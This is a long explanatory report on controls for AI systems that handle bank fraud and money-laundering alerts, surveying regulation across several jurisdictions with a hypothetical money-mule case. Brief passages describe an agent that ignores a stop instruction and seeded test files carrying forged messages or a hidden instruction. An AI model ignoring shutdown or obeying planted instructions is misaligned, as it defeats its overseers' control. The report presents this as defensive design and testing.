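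The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, with technical sophistication mattering less. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. By this reasoning, a simple program that releases the student's $4,500 needs stricter controls than a powerful language model that summarises the file.

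The OCC groups 16 components under six pillars:

1. **Purpose** covers what the AI may do. A bank may write down who can use it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must step in, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). If an agent approved only to summarise the student's file also closes the alert, an examiner may treat that as a control failure even if closing it was right.
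2. **Risk** covers the consequences of a wrong output or action. The relevant factors include whether the bank can reverse it, how it affects customers, and how sensitive the data are.
3. **Control** covers the means of preventing harmful actions, such as human approval, privacy protection and cybersecurity. It extends to the data an AI system creates, including prompts and logs, where copies of a draft SAR can end up.
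4. **Oversight** covers who monitors the AI and who is accountable for it. Monitoring may address rare events that cause serious harm as well as average performance. A wrongly closed alert is such an event, and an average can easily hide it.
5. **Resilience** covers how the bank detects a failure, contains it and recovers. An AI can run without any technical fault while it takes harmful actions, as the National Law Review notes. It could release mule payments all weekend, and a check for outages would find nothing wrong.
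6. **Assurance** covers the evidence that controls keep working, such as tests, records, audits and checks on vendors. A single validation may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes with each new prompt or vendor update, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

The OCC's framework is consistent with the experimental evidence on human review. A reviewer may need expertise, information, time and the authority to reject or stop an action, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). Approving a high volume of actions can undermine the review. The OCC warns against reducing a person's role to "a nominal click", as quoted by Crowell & Moring. An analyst who approves 420 closures a day at one minute each is at risk of this, though the OCC gives no minimum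 time per alert.

The OCC is unlikely to set a number that defines adequate reviews. Under its rule on the role of guidance, it intends to limit numerical thresholds when it describes expectations, and to make clear that any it does use are only examples. This lets small and large banks work differently, but neither can prove its reviews are adequate by citing an official number.

### Vendors behind vendors, and customers' own agents

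A bank generally remains responsible for an AI system it outsources. Greenberg Traurig says this also applies when the vendor builds its product on another company's model. The FIS agent, for example, uses Anthropic's Claude. A bank that buys the agent may have a contract only with FIS, yet a change to Claude could alter how the agent describes the student's payments. The bank therefore has reason to ask FIS for advance notice of such changes and the right to test the new version.

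The framework also distinguishes the bank's own agents and those of its providers from agents that customers use. Suppose the student had asked a personal AI agent to book the villa, and it sent the $4,500 to a fraudster. Regulation E, the US rule on consumers' electronic transfers, may apply, but Crowell & Moring consider it an open question how its authorisation rules apply when a customer uses an agent. Giving an agent access to an account does not by itself settle whether the customer authorised a disputed payment. The bank would need records of what the student told the agent to do and how the agent logged in, which an alert about nine incoming payments would not contain.

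### Where do fraud holds and alerts fall in the four tiers?

The framework also sorts AI uses into four tiers. The table follows Crowell & Moring's summary. The OCC offers the examples as illustrations, not fixed classifications.

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with some or full autonomy; hard to reverse; high impact | Releasing fraud holds, autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions |
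| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions; a person monitors it | Deciding money-laundering alerts, contacting customers, AI-assisted underwriting |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; limited sensitive data; reversible | Summarising documents for credit memos, assisted research |
| 4: Low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; a person in full control | General staff questions, productivity tools |

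Releasing a fraud hold belongs in the top tier because the money may be gone within minutes. If the AI releases the student's payment and the student is a mule, the nine senders may never get their $500 back. The examples do not include placing a hold, which is easier to reverse because the bank can release the payment the next day. But by then the group may have lost the villa, so a bank would have to justify treating holds as much less risky than releases.

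Placing money-laundering alerts in Tier 2 is more debatable. A bank can reverse a closure by reopening the alert, but it will do so only if someone discovers the mistake, and wrong closures tend to stay hidden. Automatic closure also removes the approval before the decision. Based on the framework's own factors of autonomy and consequence, a bank could reasonably put automatic closure in Tier 1, and the OCC's wording allows that.

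Drafting a SAR doesn't fit neatly into any tier. Summarising documents for a credit memo is in Tier 3, but that tier is for uses with limited data sensitivity, and few records are more sensitive than a SAR. A drafting assistant can also influence the decision through anchoring. Crowell & Moring advise banks to ask whether an AI merely assists an employee or in effect determines the outcome. The answer depends partly on how often analysts overrule the AI.

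### What can an examiner do with the framework?

The OCC says its framework for bank examiners creates no new requirements. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to use it to assess their own AI. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank doesn't need a separate statement of how much AI risk it will accept. Most of the framework's suggestions use "may" or "could".

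Examiners may refer to the framework during inspections, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Banks will probably read it closely anyway, since a bank that ignores it could be unprepared for examiners' questions.

An examiner's main formal criticism is called a matter requiring attention. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) announced a final rule on these criticisms, issued jointly with the FDIC, as part of an effort to focus on the most significant risks and violations. Since 2 November, two days before the framework came out, examiners have been able to issue one only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets the rule's test of material financial risk. Crowell & Moring explain that a possible future violation is not enough on its own.

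If an examiner finds that analysts approve nearly every closure the AI recommends and seldom open a source link, the examiner can raise this departure from the framework as a concern, but the departure alone doesn't justify a formal criticism. If one of those closures concerned a money mule whom the bank had reason to suspect and never reported, the bank may have broken the law, which gives the examiner a much stronger basis for formal criticism.

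This gives banks an incentive not to re-review even a sample of closed alerts, because they will find missed reports, each of which may be a violation. The duty to test the programme independently is the best answer to this in existing law, because neglecting the testing can itself be a violation, even if no one has found a missed money mule.

The OCC wrote the framework for its examiners of national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. It doesn't cover Amalgamated, which answers to New York's regulator and the FDIC. But according to Crowell & Moring, Reuters reported in October 2026 that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC were questioning banks about how they control AI. State regulators had published their own framework a month earlier, through the Conference of State Bank Supervisors. An examiner's question creates no legal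 duty to use a particular control, but the bank still needs an answer. The safest answer is a record of who approved the AI, for which tasks and on what evidence.

### FinCEN's proposed programme rule

The American programme requirement may soon change. FinCEN proposed a new version in April 2026 but does not appear to have finalised it. Until it does, banks must still follow the existing rule, and they can't rely on the proposal as permission to replace analysts with AI.

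The financial technology industry wants the final text to be more explicit. In comments on the banking agencies' version of the rulemaking, the American Fintech Council, a trade group, asked for "clear pathways" for adopting AI. It also asked the agencies to judge programmes by risk and outcomes and to avoid duplicative duties. Judging programmes by outcomes requires knowing what those outcomes are. A bank can count the alerts its AI closed in a month, but someone has to investigate them to find out how many involved money mules.

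### Australia wants reports that investigators can use

Australian law gives banks much less time to report suspicions than American law does. A bank must send AUSTRAC a suspicious matter report within three business days of forming a suspicion, or within 24 hours if the suspicion concerns terrorism financing. These deadlines make software that drafts a report in seconds attractive to banks.

AUSTRAC has reportedly warned banks about low-quality reports generated with AI, but Australian law doesn't forbid banks to draft reports with a language model. In its published guide to writing these reports, the agency stresses the need to explain clearly why the bank is suspicious.

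An AI can fill in every field correctly and still fail at that explanation. In the student's case, it could write four pages about the nine payments, the definition of a money mule and the risks of foreign transfers. An investigator would learn more from two sentences saying that the company has no website, that three other customers under investigation paid it, and that the bank could not confirm a booking. The longer report looks more thorough, but a person at AUSTRAC would need more time to find that it contains little useful information.

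### The European Union treats fraud detection lightly, but not account decisions

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses. The list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, with an express exception for detecting financial fraud. Monitoring for money laundering is not on the list, so these duties usually don't apply to a bank's alert assistant. But the exception depends on what the system is for. If the bank also used the student's mule score to refuse an overdraft, it would be using the score to help assess creditworthiness, and the exception might no longer apply.

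Since February 2025, a separate ban in the Act has forbidden using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. AI that supports a person's assessment of objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity remains lawful. Nine payments and a transfer are objective, verifiable facts, but the analyst still has to find out whether they are linked to a crime. A score based only on the student's age and nationality would be much closer to the ban. The money-mule system that Zhang and colleagues described is further from it because, although age had the most influence, the system also used many features of the customer's transactions.

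Data-protection law matters more for individual customers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions authorised by a law that also protects the person's interests. Closing an alert hardly affects the student, so Article 22 does little to stop a bank from automating it. Restricting the student's account is more likely to fall under Article 22, because the student relies on the account for rent and food.

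A bank can't avoid Article 22 just by having an analyst click "approve". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an AI that only recommends restrictions if analysts accept nearly all its recommendations.

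From 10 July 2027, the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation adds rules made for banks. Article 76 allows them to take decisions through automated processing or AI under three conditions:

- The system may use only data that the bank obtained through customer due diligence, the checks on who its customers are and what they do.
- A person must meaningfully intervene in certain decisions, including whether to accept or keep a customer and whether to apply stricter checks.
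- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicion report.

The condition on data could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Due diligence includes monitoring the account, so the student's transactions should meet the condition, but it is less clear whether a message to the bank's chat assistant about a holiday villa does. If a bank's lawyers read the condition narrowly, they will withhold the message from the AI, and the summary will lack the one fact that clears the student.

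Article 76 does not require a person to make the decision to close an alert or, on its face, to hold a single payment by an existing customer. The GDPR may still apply to a hold with serious effects. The regulation forbids banks from outsourcing the approval of their criteria for detecting suspicious transactions. For example, a vendor can propose that nine senders in five days should trigger an alert, but the bank itself must approve the rule.

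The right to an explanation will be difficult to apply alongside the ban on disclosure. A bank that closes the student's account must explain the decision without revealing that it has assessed the transactions for suspicion. If that assessment was the only reason for the closure, the bank may be able to explain very little.

### Britain now permits more automated decisions

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been allowed to automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and give them access to a person who can intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was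 meaningfully involved, so the rules still apply when a bank employee gives only token approval.

These safeguards suit fraud holds better than laundering cases. If the bank's AI stops the student's payment because the villa company resembles a known scam, the bank can explain this and ask to see the booking. If the AI suspects the student of laundering, the explanation could be tipping off. British law also makes it a crime for bank staff to ignore grounds for suspicion, punishable by up to five years in prison. A bank that automates account restrictions will need lawyers to work out in advance what it can tell each group of customers.

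The FCA has no rulebook for AI. In September 2025 it confirmed that it did not plan to write one and would rely on existing rules. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes named senior managers answerable for their part of the business. Both are binding and let the FCA ask who was responsible when an AI wrongly restricted the student's account, but neither specifies how many such errors are acceptable. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year.

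### Singapore and Hong Kong

Notice 626 from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) sets Singapore's binding rules on money laundering for banks. It requires banks to monitor customers' transactions and does not exempt alerts that an AI handles. In November 2025, MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents. Under the proposal, a bank would keep an inventory of its AI and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the bank relies on it. Institutions would have 12 months to adapt after MAS issues the final version.

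The proposed test of reliance would catch differences in how banks use the same software that the OCC's tiers can miss. For example, two banks could use the same drafting assistant for the student's alert, with analysts at one reading the whole file and analysts at the other reading only the summary. The software is equally autonomous at both banks, but the second relies on it far more.

Hong Kong has gone furthest in encouraging banks to use AI. In September 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) asked them to study whether they could use it to monitor suspicious activity, and to submit a plan by the end of March 2025. The HKMA was more cautious in its August 2024 circular on customer-facing generative AI, where it expects banks to keep a person in the loop during the early stage of use. These circulars set out supervisory expectations, while the duties to monitor accounts and report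 suspicion come from legislation.

### Should regulators push banks to adopt AI faster?

Some American legislators think uncertainty about regulation keeps banks using old systems. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, would let firms test AI projects under terms agreed with their regulator. Its supporters have a reasonable point, because a bank rarely has to defend a familiar detection rule, even if 95% of its alerts are false, but has to explain every mistake if it tries an AI system.

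Regulators had already tried to reduce this fear. In December 2018, American agencies said that an anti-money-laundering pilot project should not in itself lead to criticism, even if it failed. Eight years later, the OCC supports what it calls the reasonable adoption of AI, in line with the President's executive order. The debate is now more about how much evidence banks need before they use AI than about whether they may use it.

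Authorities that receive the reports worry instead that AI will lead banks to file too many of little use, a concern reflected in AUSTRAC's reported warning. When a report takes hours to write, the effort limits how many a bank files. Suppose a bank files 1,000 reports a year and 4% of them, or 40, lead to follow-up by the police. AI then makes drafting so quick that the bank files 3,000. If only 1% of the extra 2,000 are useful, the police get 20 more leads, for a total of 60, but have to sort through three times as many reports. The useful share falls from 4% to 2%. The 1% is an assumption, but such a result is plausible because a bank takes little legal risk by reporting too much.

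Supporters can reply that AI could also reduce the number of reports. A system that finds the villa message, confirms the booking and clears the student makes a report unnecessary. Authorities can also use AI to sort the reports they receive. The same software could increase or reduce needless reports, depending on what banks do with the time they save. The number of reports filed or alerts closed doesn't show which has happened. Regulators would have to track how many reports investigators found useful and tell the banks, which American authorities seldom do for individual reports.

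The two sides' concerns are largely compatible. A regulator could let banks test AI freely on past alerts, where mistakes affect nobody, and ask for measured error rates before the AI closes alerts or writes reports in live use. None of the texts above requires exactly that.

### What is binding where

| Place | Binding law | Guidance, proposals and law not yet in force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anti-money-laundering programme with independent testing; SAR within 30 days, or 60 without a suspect | SR 26-2 (April 2026), which excludes generative and agentic AI; OCC framework for examiners (November 2026); FinCEN's proposed programme rule (April 2026) |
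| New York | Part 504, on testing and certifying transaction monitoring at state-chartered banks | AI advisory (May 2026) |
| Australia | Report within three business days, or 24 hours for terrorism financing | AUSTRAC's guide to writing reports |
| European Union | GDPR, Article 22 (2018); AI Act's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits (February 2025) | Article 76 on automated decisions, binding from 10 July 2027 |
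| United Kingdom | Duty to report suspicion; safeguards for automated decisions (February 2026); Consumer Duty; senior managers' accountability | FCA's position that existing rules suffice (September 2025) |
| Singapore | Notice 626, on monitoring and reporting | MAS guidelines on AI risk, as proposed in November 2025 |
| Hong Kong | Statutory duties to monitor accounts and report suspicion | HKMA circulars on generative AI (August 2024) and on AI monitoring (September 2024) |

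## Which controls are the minimum before live use?

No authority has published an agreed minimum set of controls for AI that handles fraud and money-laundering alerts. The OCC's framework sorts AI uses into four tiers but doesn't assign fixed controls to any of them, according to Greenberg Traurig. The state regulators' September 2026 framework is a "discretionary tool" for examiners and creates no new requirements, according to National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* (2026).

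The Cyber Risk Institute has published a much longer list of controls for AI in finance generally. Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a law firm's note on that list, counts 230 control objectives and predicts that examiners will ask who owns each control and where the bank has implemented it. A bank still has to work out which of the 230 an alert assistant needs.

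The controls below are therefore a proposal, drawn from official texts, published advice and the evidence in earlier sections. The advice comes mainly from Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) on permitted use, National Law Review (2026) on contracts and incidents, PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* on stopping an agent, and Phelps Dunbar's *Agentic AI* (2025), which proposes safeguards for community banks whose agents assemble SARs.

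### Controls for each level of AI role

In 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, compared AI to electronic trading, which first gave traders information, then assisted them and finally traded for them. He wanted banks to enter each stage of AI use only once they had proper controls and clear accountability, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024). The table applies that idea to the four levels of AI role. Controls marked "Inference" follow from the evidence, but no named source proposes them in this form.

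| Control | Drafting | Recommending | Automatic closure | Acting on accounts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement of permitted use; named owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mayer Brown |
| Access limits by case and role; least privilege | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | FinCEN; Greenberg Traurig |
| Source links; separate fields for fact and inference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Torres and colleagues; inference |
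| Section for innocent explanations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inference from Cho and colleagues |
| A person signs off every SAR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Phelps Dunbar |
| Log, version record, approval of changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Greenberg Traurig; Mayer Brown |
| Vendor terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | National Law Review |
| Stop mechanism and manual fallback | Off switch, tested fallback | Same | Also an automatic stop | Also staff on call at all hours | Greenberg Traurig; PYMNTS |
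| Response plan | For SAR disclosure | Also for wrongly closed alerts | Same | Also for wrongful holds | National Law Review; inference |
| Second search for contrary evidence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inference from Fox and colleagues |
| Confidence taken from measured outcomes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inference from Michael and colleagues |
| Evidence shown before the recommendation; seeded cases in the queue | No | Yes | For alerts people still decide | For alerts people still decide | Inference; Epping and colleagues |
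| Independent re-review of closed alerts | No | Yes | Yes, with a larger sample | If it also closes alerts | Inference from Beck and colleagues |
| Reader separate from actor; rate limits | No | No | Yes | Yes | Dziemian and colleagues; Greenberg Traurig |
| Fixed list of alert types the AI may close | No | No | Yes | If it also closes alerts | Inference |
| Caps on holds; prompt human review of each | No | No | No | Yes | Inference |

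Even an AI that only writes drafts reads confidential reports, and analysts may copy its sentences into new reports. From its first day of use, it can leak confidential information, claim more than the evidence supports, and omit facts, so most of the controls in the table apply to it too.

When the AI also recommends an outcome, analysts may accept it without forming an independent view. The controls added at this level give analysts a reason to look at the evidence and let the bank measure how often they do so.

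When alerts close automatically, software has to enforce the conditions for closing them, and re-review becomes the main way to find mistakes. A forged message about a villa also becomes more useful to a criminal, who no longer has to convince a person.

An agent that acts on accounts can harm customers within hours, long before a weekly sample could reveal the problem. Caps on its actions and prompt human review limit how many customers it can harm before somebody notices.

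### Permitted use and a named owner

The written statement sets out what the system is for, who may use it, which data it can read, what it may do alone, and when it must stop and ask. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC suggests wording the limits so that someone can test them. "Helps analysts with alerts" is too vague to test. "Reads the file of the open alert, cannot open another customer's file, and cannot change a case's status" is specific enough, because a tester can try each forbidden action and see whether it succeeds.

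The statement also helps the bank notice new uses of the system, such as a branch employee reading the analysts' summaries before phoning customers. The bank should review each new use as if it were a new system, even if the software hasn't changed.

One named person should own the system and have the authority to switch it off, with a deputy to cover absences. A committee can advise, but it can't respond quickly outside working hours. The owner should preferably not be the manager responsible for the alert backlog, since switching off the AI increases it.

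### A log that can explain a decision

Six months after the bank closed the invented student's alert, the police might ask why. To answer, the bank needs to reconstruct what the AI read and did and what the analyst did next. Greenberg Traurig advise keeping the inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes. For the student's alert, the log would hold:

- the records each search returned, including the villa message if it was among them
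- the full prompt and the AI's output, before and after the analyst's edits
- the versions of the model, the prompt and the data sources
- every tool call, with its result
- which source links the analyst opened, the decision, the written reason and the time

The bank needs a complete log of each case when it is handled, because a language model may write something different if the same prompt is run again later. The log should also include copies of the records as they were that day. If the foreign company later gets a higher risk rating and the log only links to its live record, the decision to close the alert will look careless.

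A model's explanation of its answer is weaker evidence than the list of records it received, because the explanation may not describe what produced the answer.

Phelps Dunbar calls for audit logs that nobody can alter. These logs need the same access rules as the SARs. The bank also has to design them so that entries are deleted when the retention period ends, because deletion is difficult to add to an unalterable log later.

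### Versions and approval of changes

Every output should carry the version numbers of the model, the prompt and the set of data sources, because a change to any of them can change a summary. If an engineer rewrites "what do the records show?" as "list the red flags", the summaries become one-sided even though the model is the same. If the search stops including the message archive, summaries lose customers' explanations without any error message.

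The owner approves each change after someone has run the new version on a fixed set of test cases. Changes to what the agent is allowed to do also need approval because, as Steptoe notes, new authority or access can alter an agent's risk even when the model stays the same. A drafting assistant that gains a tool for closing alerts moves up two levels and needs the controls for its new level.

Changes the bank doesn't know about are the hardest to control. PYMNTS reports that a vendor can switch to a new underlying model or add an agent under a contract signed before either existed. The bank should lock the model version where the vendor allows it and run the same few invented cases every night, so that it can spot a sudden change in the answers even if the vendor sent no notice.

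Some updates, such as a vendor's fix for a security hole, can't wait for a full test. The bank can install the update at once and limit what the AI is allowed to do until the test is complete. For a few days, an agent that normally closes alerts would only recommend what to do with them.

### Stopping the AI and working without it

A kill switch lets a person turn the agent off. A circuit breaker does so automatically when some measure passes a limit, such as when the agent closes twice as many alerts in an hour as it ever has. Both should cut off the agent's access to the bank's systems rather than rely on telling it to stop, because an agent that is already misbehaving may ignore the instruction.

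The bank needs to test the switch under realistic conditions. According to PYMNTS, an exercise can show whether staff have the access and authority to contain an agent while the banking service keeps running. It may reveal, for example, that the only employee with the required password is away.

Doing the work by hand afterwards is harder. Suppose a bank receives 4,200 alerts a day and has ten analysts who each work seven hours. With AI, each alert takes one minute and the team can keep up. Without it, each alert takes five minutes, so the team can handle only 840 a day and the backlog grows by 3,360. After three days the backlog is 10,080 alerts, and when the AI returns the team has no spare time to clear it.

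A bank that has cut its staff to match the AI's speed has no working fallback for an AI outage, even if it has one on paper. It needs people in other departments who can do triage, and a rule for which alerts come first. It also has to keep track of reporting deadlines, which still apply during an outage. To keep analysts in practice, the bank could have part of the team work without the AI for one day each month. This takes extra time, but the bank also learns how long manual triage takes.

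### When the assistant reveals a SAR

For AI incidents in general, National Law Review recommends preparing to suspend agents, revoke their access, preserve prompts and logs, reverse unauthorised actions and keep essential services running. The implications for an accidental SAR disclosure are inferred from the confidentiality rules described earlier.

Suppose the chat assistant tells the hypothetical student that "our investigations team has filed its report". The bank should first cut off the assistant's access to case records and save the conversation. A small group already cleared to handle SARs should then search the logs for similar answers to other customers, because the same fault may have exposed other reports.

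Apologising to the student would make things worse, because a message asking them to disregard what the assistant wrote about a report confirms that there is one. Staff who take the student's next call need the same fixed answer that every customer gets, and they don't need to know why the call matters.

The bank's lawyers decide the same day whom to notify. In the United States, that would probably include FinCEN and the bank's regulator. Any investigator working on the case should learn of the leak quickly, since a customer who really is a mule may empty the account or destroy evidence. If the answer also identified the cashier who raised the suspicion, the bank has to consider that employee's safety first.

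### When a batch of closures was wrong

A fault in an AI can affect every alert it handles while the fault lasts. Suppose the search for links to other customers fails on 1 May and returns nothing, so the AI finds no connection between the student's payee and the three customers under investigation. It keeps closing 200 alerts a day until someone notices the fault 15 days later.

The version record and the log let the bank list exactly those 3,000 alerts. Reviewing them again at five minutes each takes 250 hours. If the bank can't tell when the fault began and its last good test was 90 days ago, it has to review 18,000 alerts, which takes 1,500 hours.

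The team should start with accounts that are still active or hold money, because the bank can still prevent harm there. Analysts use the original records to decide whether to file late reports. Lawyers should settle in advance what counts as the date the bank first detected a reportable fact, because a regulator may argue that the 30 days to file began before the bank discovered the problem. The AI should not close alerts again until the bank has found the cause and tested the fix.

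After a batch of wrongful holds, the bank has to identify the affected customers, release their money and decide whether to compensate them for losses such as a forfeited villa booking.

### What the vendor's contract should cover

Four subjects matter most in the contract with an AI vendor.

**Data use and retention.** The vendor may use case files only to provide the service and may not train models on them. The contract sets how long the vendor keeps prompts and answers and applies the same limits to any other company whose model the vendor uses.

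**Notice of changes.** The vendor tells the bank before changing the model, the built-in instructions or the agent's abilities. Without notice, the bank's approval process covers only the changes the bank makes itself.

One minimum control is a contract that lets the bank run its own test cases, including attacks, on the version it will use, and lets it share the results with its regulator. Some vendors forbid attacks on their systems unless the contract permits them. National Law Review suggests adding audit rights and a duty to cooperate with investigations.

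**Liability.** The contract determines who pays when the AI causes a loss. Suppose the bank pays $200,000 a year and the vendor limits its liability to one year's fees. Three unlawful SAR disclosures at FinCEN's maximum civil penalty of $100,000 each would exceed that limit, and the contract may not cover penalties at all. Insurance may not cover the difference. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a report that standard policies leave significant gaps in cover for losses from generative AI.

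When a vendor operates the agent, Mayer Brown would also write the statement of permitted use into the contract. The vendor would then have to report any action outside that use, even if it caused no harm. These reports are useful because an agent that harmlessly opened the wrong customer's file may do so again and cause harm.

A bank can transfer the cost of a failure by contract, but not its legal duty to report suspicion. Hsu argued in 2024 that most of the responsibility for faulty AI lay with the companies using it, and suggested dividing that responsibility as in cloud computing, where the provider and customer are each responsible for specific parts of the service.

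### The September 2026 proposal on third-party risk

On 11 September 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the regulator of credit unions proposed new guidance on managing vendors and other outside companies. It would replace the 2023 guidance, which stays in effect until the agencies adopt a final version. They extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

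The proposal would not require any of the four terms above. It states that there "are no generally applicable expected contract terms" even for higher-risk relationships, as quoted in National Law Review's *New Proposed Risk Management Guidance*. The agencies think many banks treated the 2023 guidance as a checklist. Under the proposal, departing from the guidance would not by itself justify supervisory action, though violations of law and unsafe practices still could.

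A relationship would count as higher-risk if a failure could cause a real violation of law, serious financial harm or major disruption, and there is a material likelihood of that happening. An agent that closes alerts on its own could well meet this test, because wrong closures lead to missed reports. A drafting assistant is less likely to meet it, although a leaked SAR is also a violation. The test is therefore consistent with scaling controls to the AI's role.

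The proposal is less strict about subcontractors than the OCC's framework for AI appears to be. A vendor's use of a subcontractor would not create a separate relationship that the bank must oversee, according to National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Under the proposal, a bank using the FIS agent would supervise FIS and rely on it to supervise Anthropic, whereas the OCC's framework draws attention to AI providers that have no contract with the bank.

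A bank could also accept risks it can't remove, including when it lacks the bargaining power to get better terms. That is sensible for a drafting tool whose vendor refuses to pay for errors, but it is a poor basis for closing alerts automatically. If a vendor won't give notice of changes or allow tests, the bank can't know what is closing its alerts and should keep the AI at a lower level.

### The same alert with two different systems

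Suppose the student's alert arrives at 4 p.m. on a Friday, with the $4,500 still pending and the villa payment due Monday at noon.

A drafting-only assistant reads the file and writes a summary with source links. An analyst opens the villa message, looks up the company in a registry and decides whether to release the money, so nothing the assistant writes can delay the payment by itself. If the summary leaves out the message, the analyst may still find it, because the decision requires reading the records. If the assistant stops working, the analyst writes the summary.

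A bank whose agent can place holds needs all of those controls, and the software must also search for innocent explanations before it acts. The component that reads the messages passes only the label "travel, unconfirmed" to the component that places holds. The second component can hold up to a set number of pending payments per hour but can't release any.

The agent places a hold at 4.01 p.m., and a person on duty has to review it by 6 p.m. If nobody does, the hold should pass to a more senior employee. Releasing the money automatically would let a money mule get it by waiting, while leaving the hold in place could make the group lose its villa. Where the law allows, the student gets an approved message asking what the payment is for.

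If the owner switches the agent off on Saturday, the fallback team has to take over its open holds, sorted by payment deadline. Otherwise the student's money might stay frozen until someone opens the queue on Monday afternoon. A drafting assistant needs fewer controls largely because it leaves no unfinished actions when it is switched off.

### Can a small bank afford this?

A community bank may have a compliance team of three and no engineer who could test a language model. Its vendor may offer a standard contract and decline to discuss changes. In November 2025 the OCC, a US bank regulator, asked community banks (which it defines as those with less than $30 billion in assets) about problems with contract terms, fees and checks on vendors, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC eases community bank BSA rules, seeks input on core providers* (2025). Critics could also argue that requiring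 controls only large banks can afford would keep smaller banks from benefiting from AI.

A small bank can limit the AI's role, often with little loss. Suppose a bank has 40 alerts a week, or 2,080 a year. At five minutes each, triage takes about 173 hours a year, which is the most that automatic closure could save. Testing, re-review and an on-call rota could easily take longer.

Writing SARs is probably a bigger burden. At four SARs per hundred alerts, the bank files about 83 a year. By the Bank Policy Institute's disputed average of 21.41 hours per SAR, they would take about 1,780 hours, some of which may overlap with triage. Even at a tenth of that average, which is close to FinCEN's estimate, they would take 178 hours. A drafting assistant is meant for this work and needs the fewest controls.

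Small banks can also share the cost of checking vendors through consortia, which the September proposal endorses, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Three of the agencies also issued a companion statement on core providers, the companies that run many community banks' ledgers. They said they would scrutinize providers more closely if their contracts restrict connections to other vendors' software. That could make it easier for a small bank to choose an assistant with acceptable terms.

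Limiting an assistant's role doesn't remove every risk. According to Jones Day, the OCC's lowest tier is for tools with no exposed customer or financial data, so an assistant that reads case files doesn't belong there even if it only drafts. When one analyst has a long queue, a recommendation to close an alert can become an automatic closure in practice. A small bank that can't meet the controls in the drafting column should keep language models away from case files.

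A bank that uses no AI would still need a rule for its staff, who can open a public chatbot in any browser. Michigan's financial regulator encourages firms without AI to adopt at least a policy on employees' use of it, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026).

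## How can a bank test whether the controls work?

A bank should find out how often the AI fails on the bank's own alerts before those failures affect customers. A vendor's demonstration is not enough, because the vendor picked the cases. The bank therefore builds a test set and runs the AI on it before release. It then runs the AI on live alerts without letting it affect any case, releases it for a small share of alerts, and keeps measuring how often it fails.

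*Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang, 2026) describes a similar release process with six stages. Investigators decide the correct answers, software checks the outputs' format and compliance with policy, automatic measures compare them with reference answers, and a panel of AI graders scores them. The bank then promotes or rejects the new version and monitors it in use.

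### Building the test set

The best test cases come from the bank's own closed alerts, provided enough time has passed to learn how they turned out. The bank may learn this from a police inquiry about the account, for example, or a call from a victim's bank. Waiting a year reveals more outcomes, but criminals may have changed their methods by then, so the test set also needs recent cases.

Seeded cases cover situations missing from the archive. For example, an engineer can copy the invented student's file and make one version without the villa message, one with a forged invoice, one with a hidden instruction, and one with a suspicious activity report (SAR) on record.

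A mistake in the planted cases can reverse a test's result. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) built 12,200 synthetic customers, some based on people on the British and EU sanctions lists, and had three language models clear or escalate the resulting alerts. Under the written policy, a small difference in the date of birth, such as a swapped day and month, was not a reason to clear a customer. Huyut decided in advance to count a model as safe if it missed at most 2 percentage points more listed people than a simple rule did, after allowing for chance.

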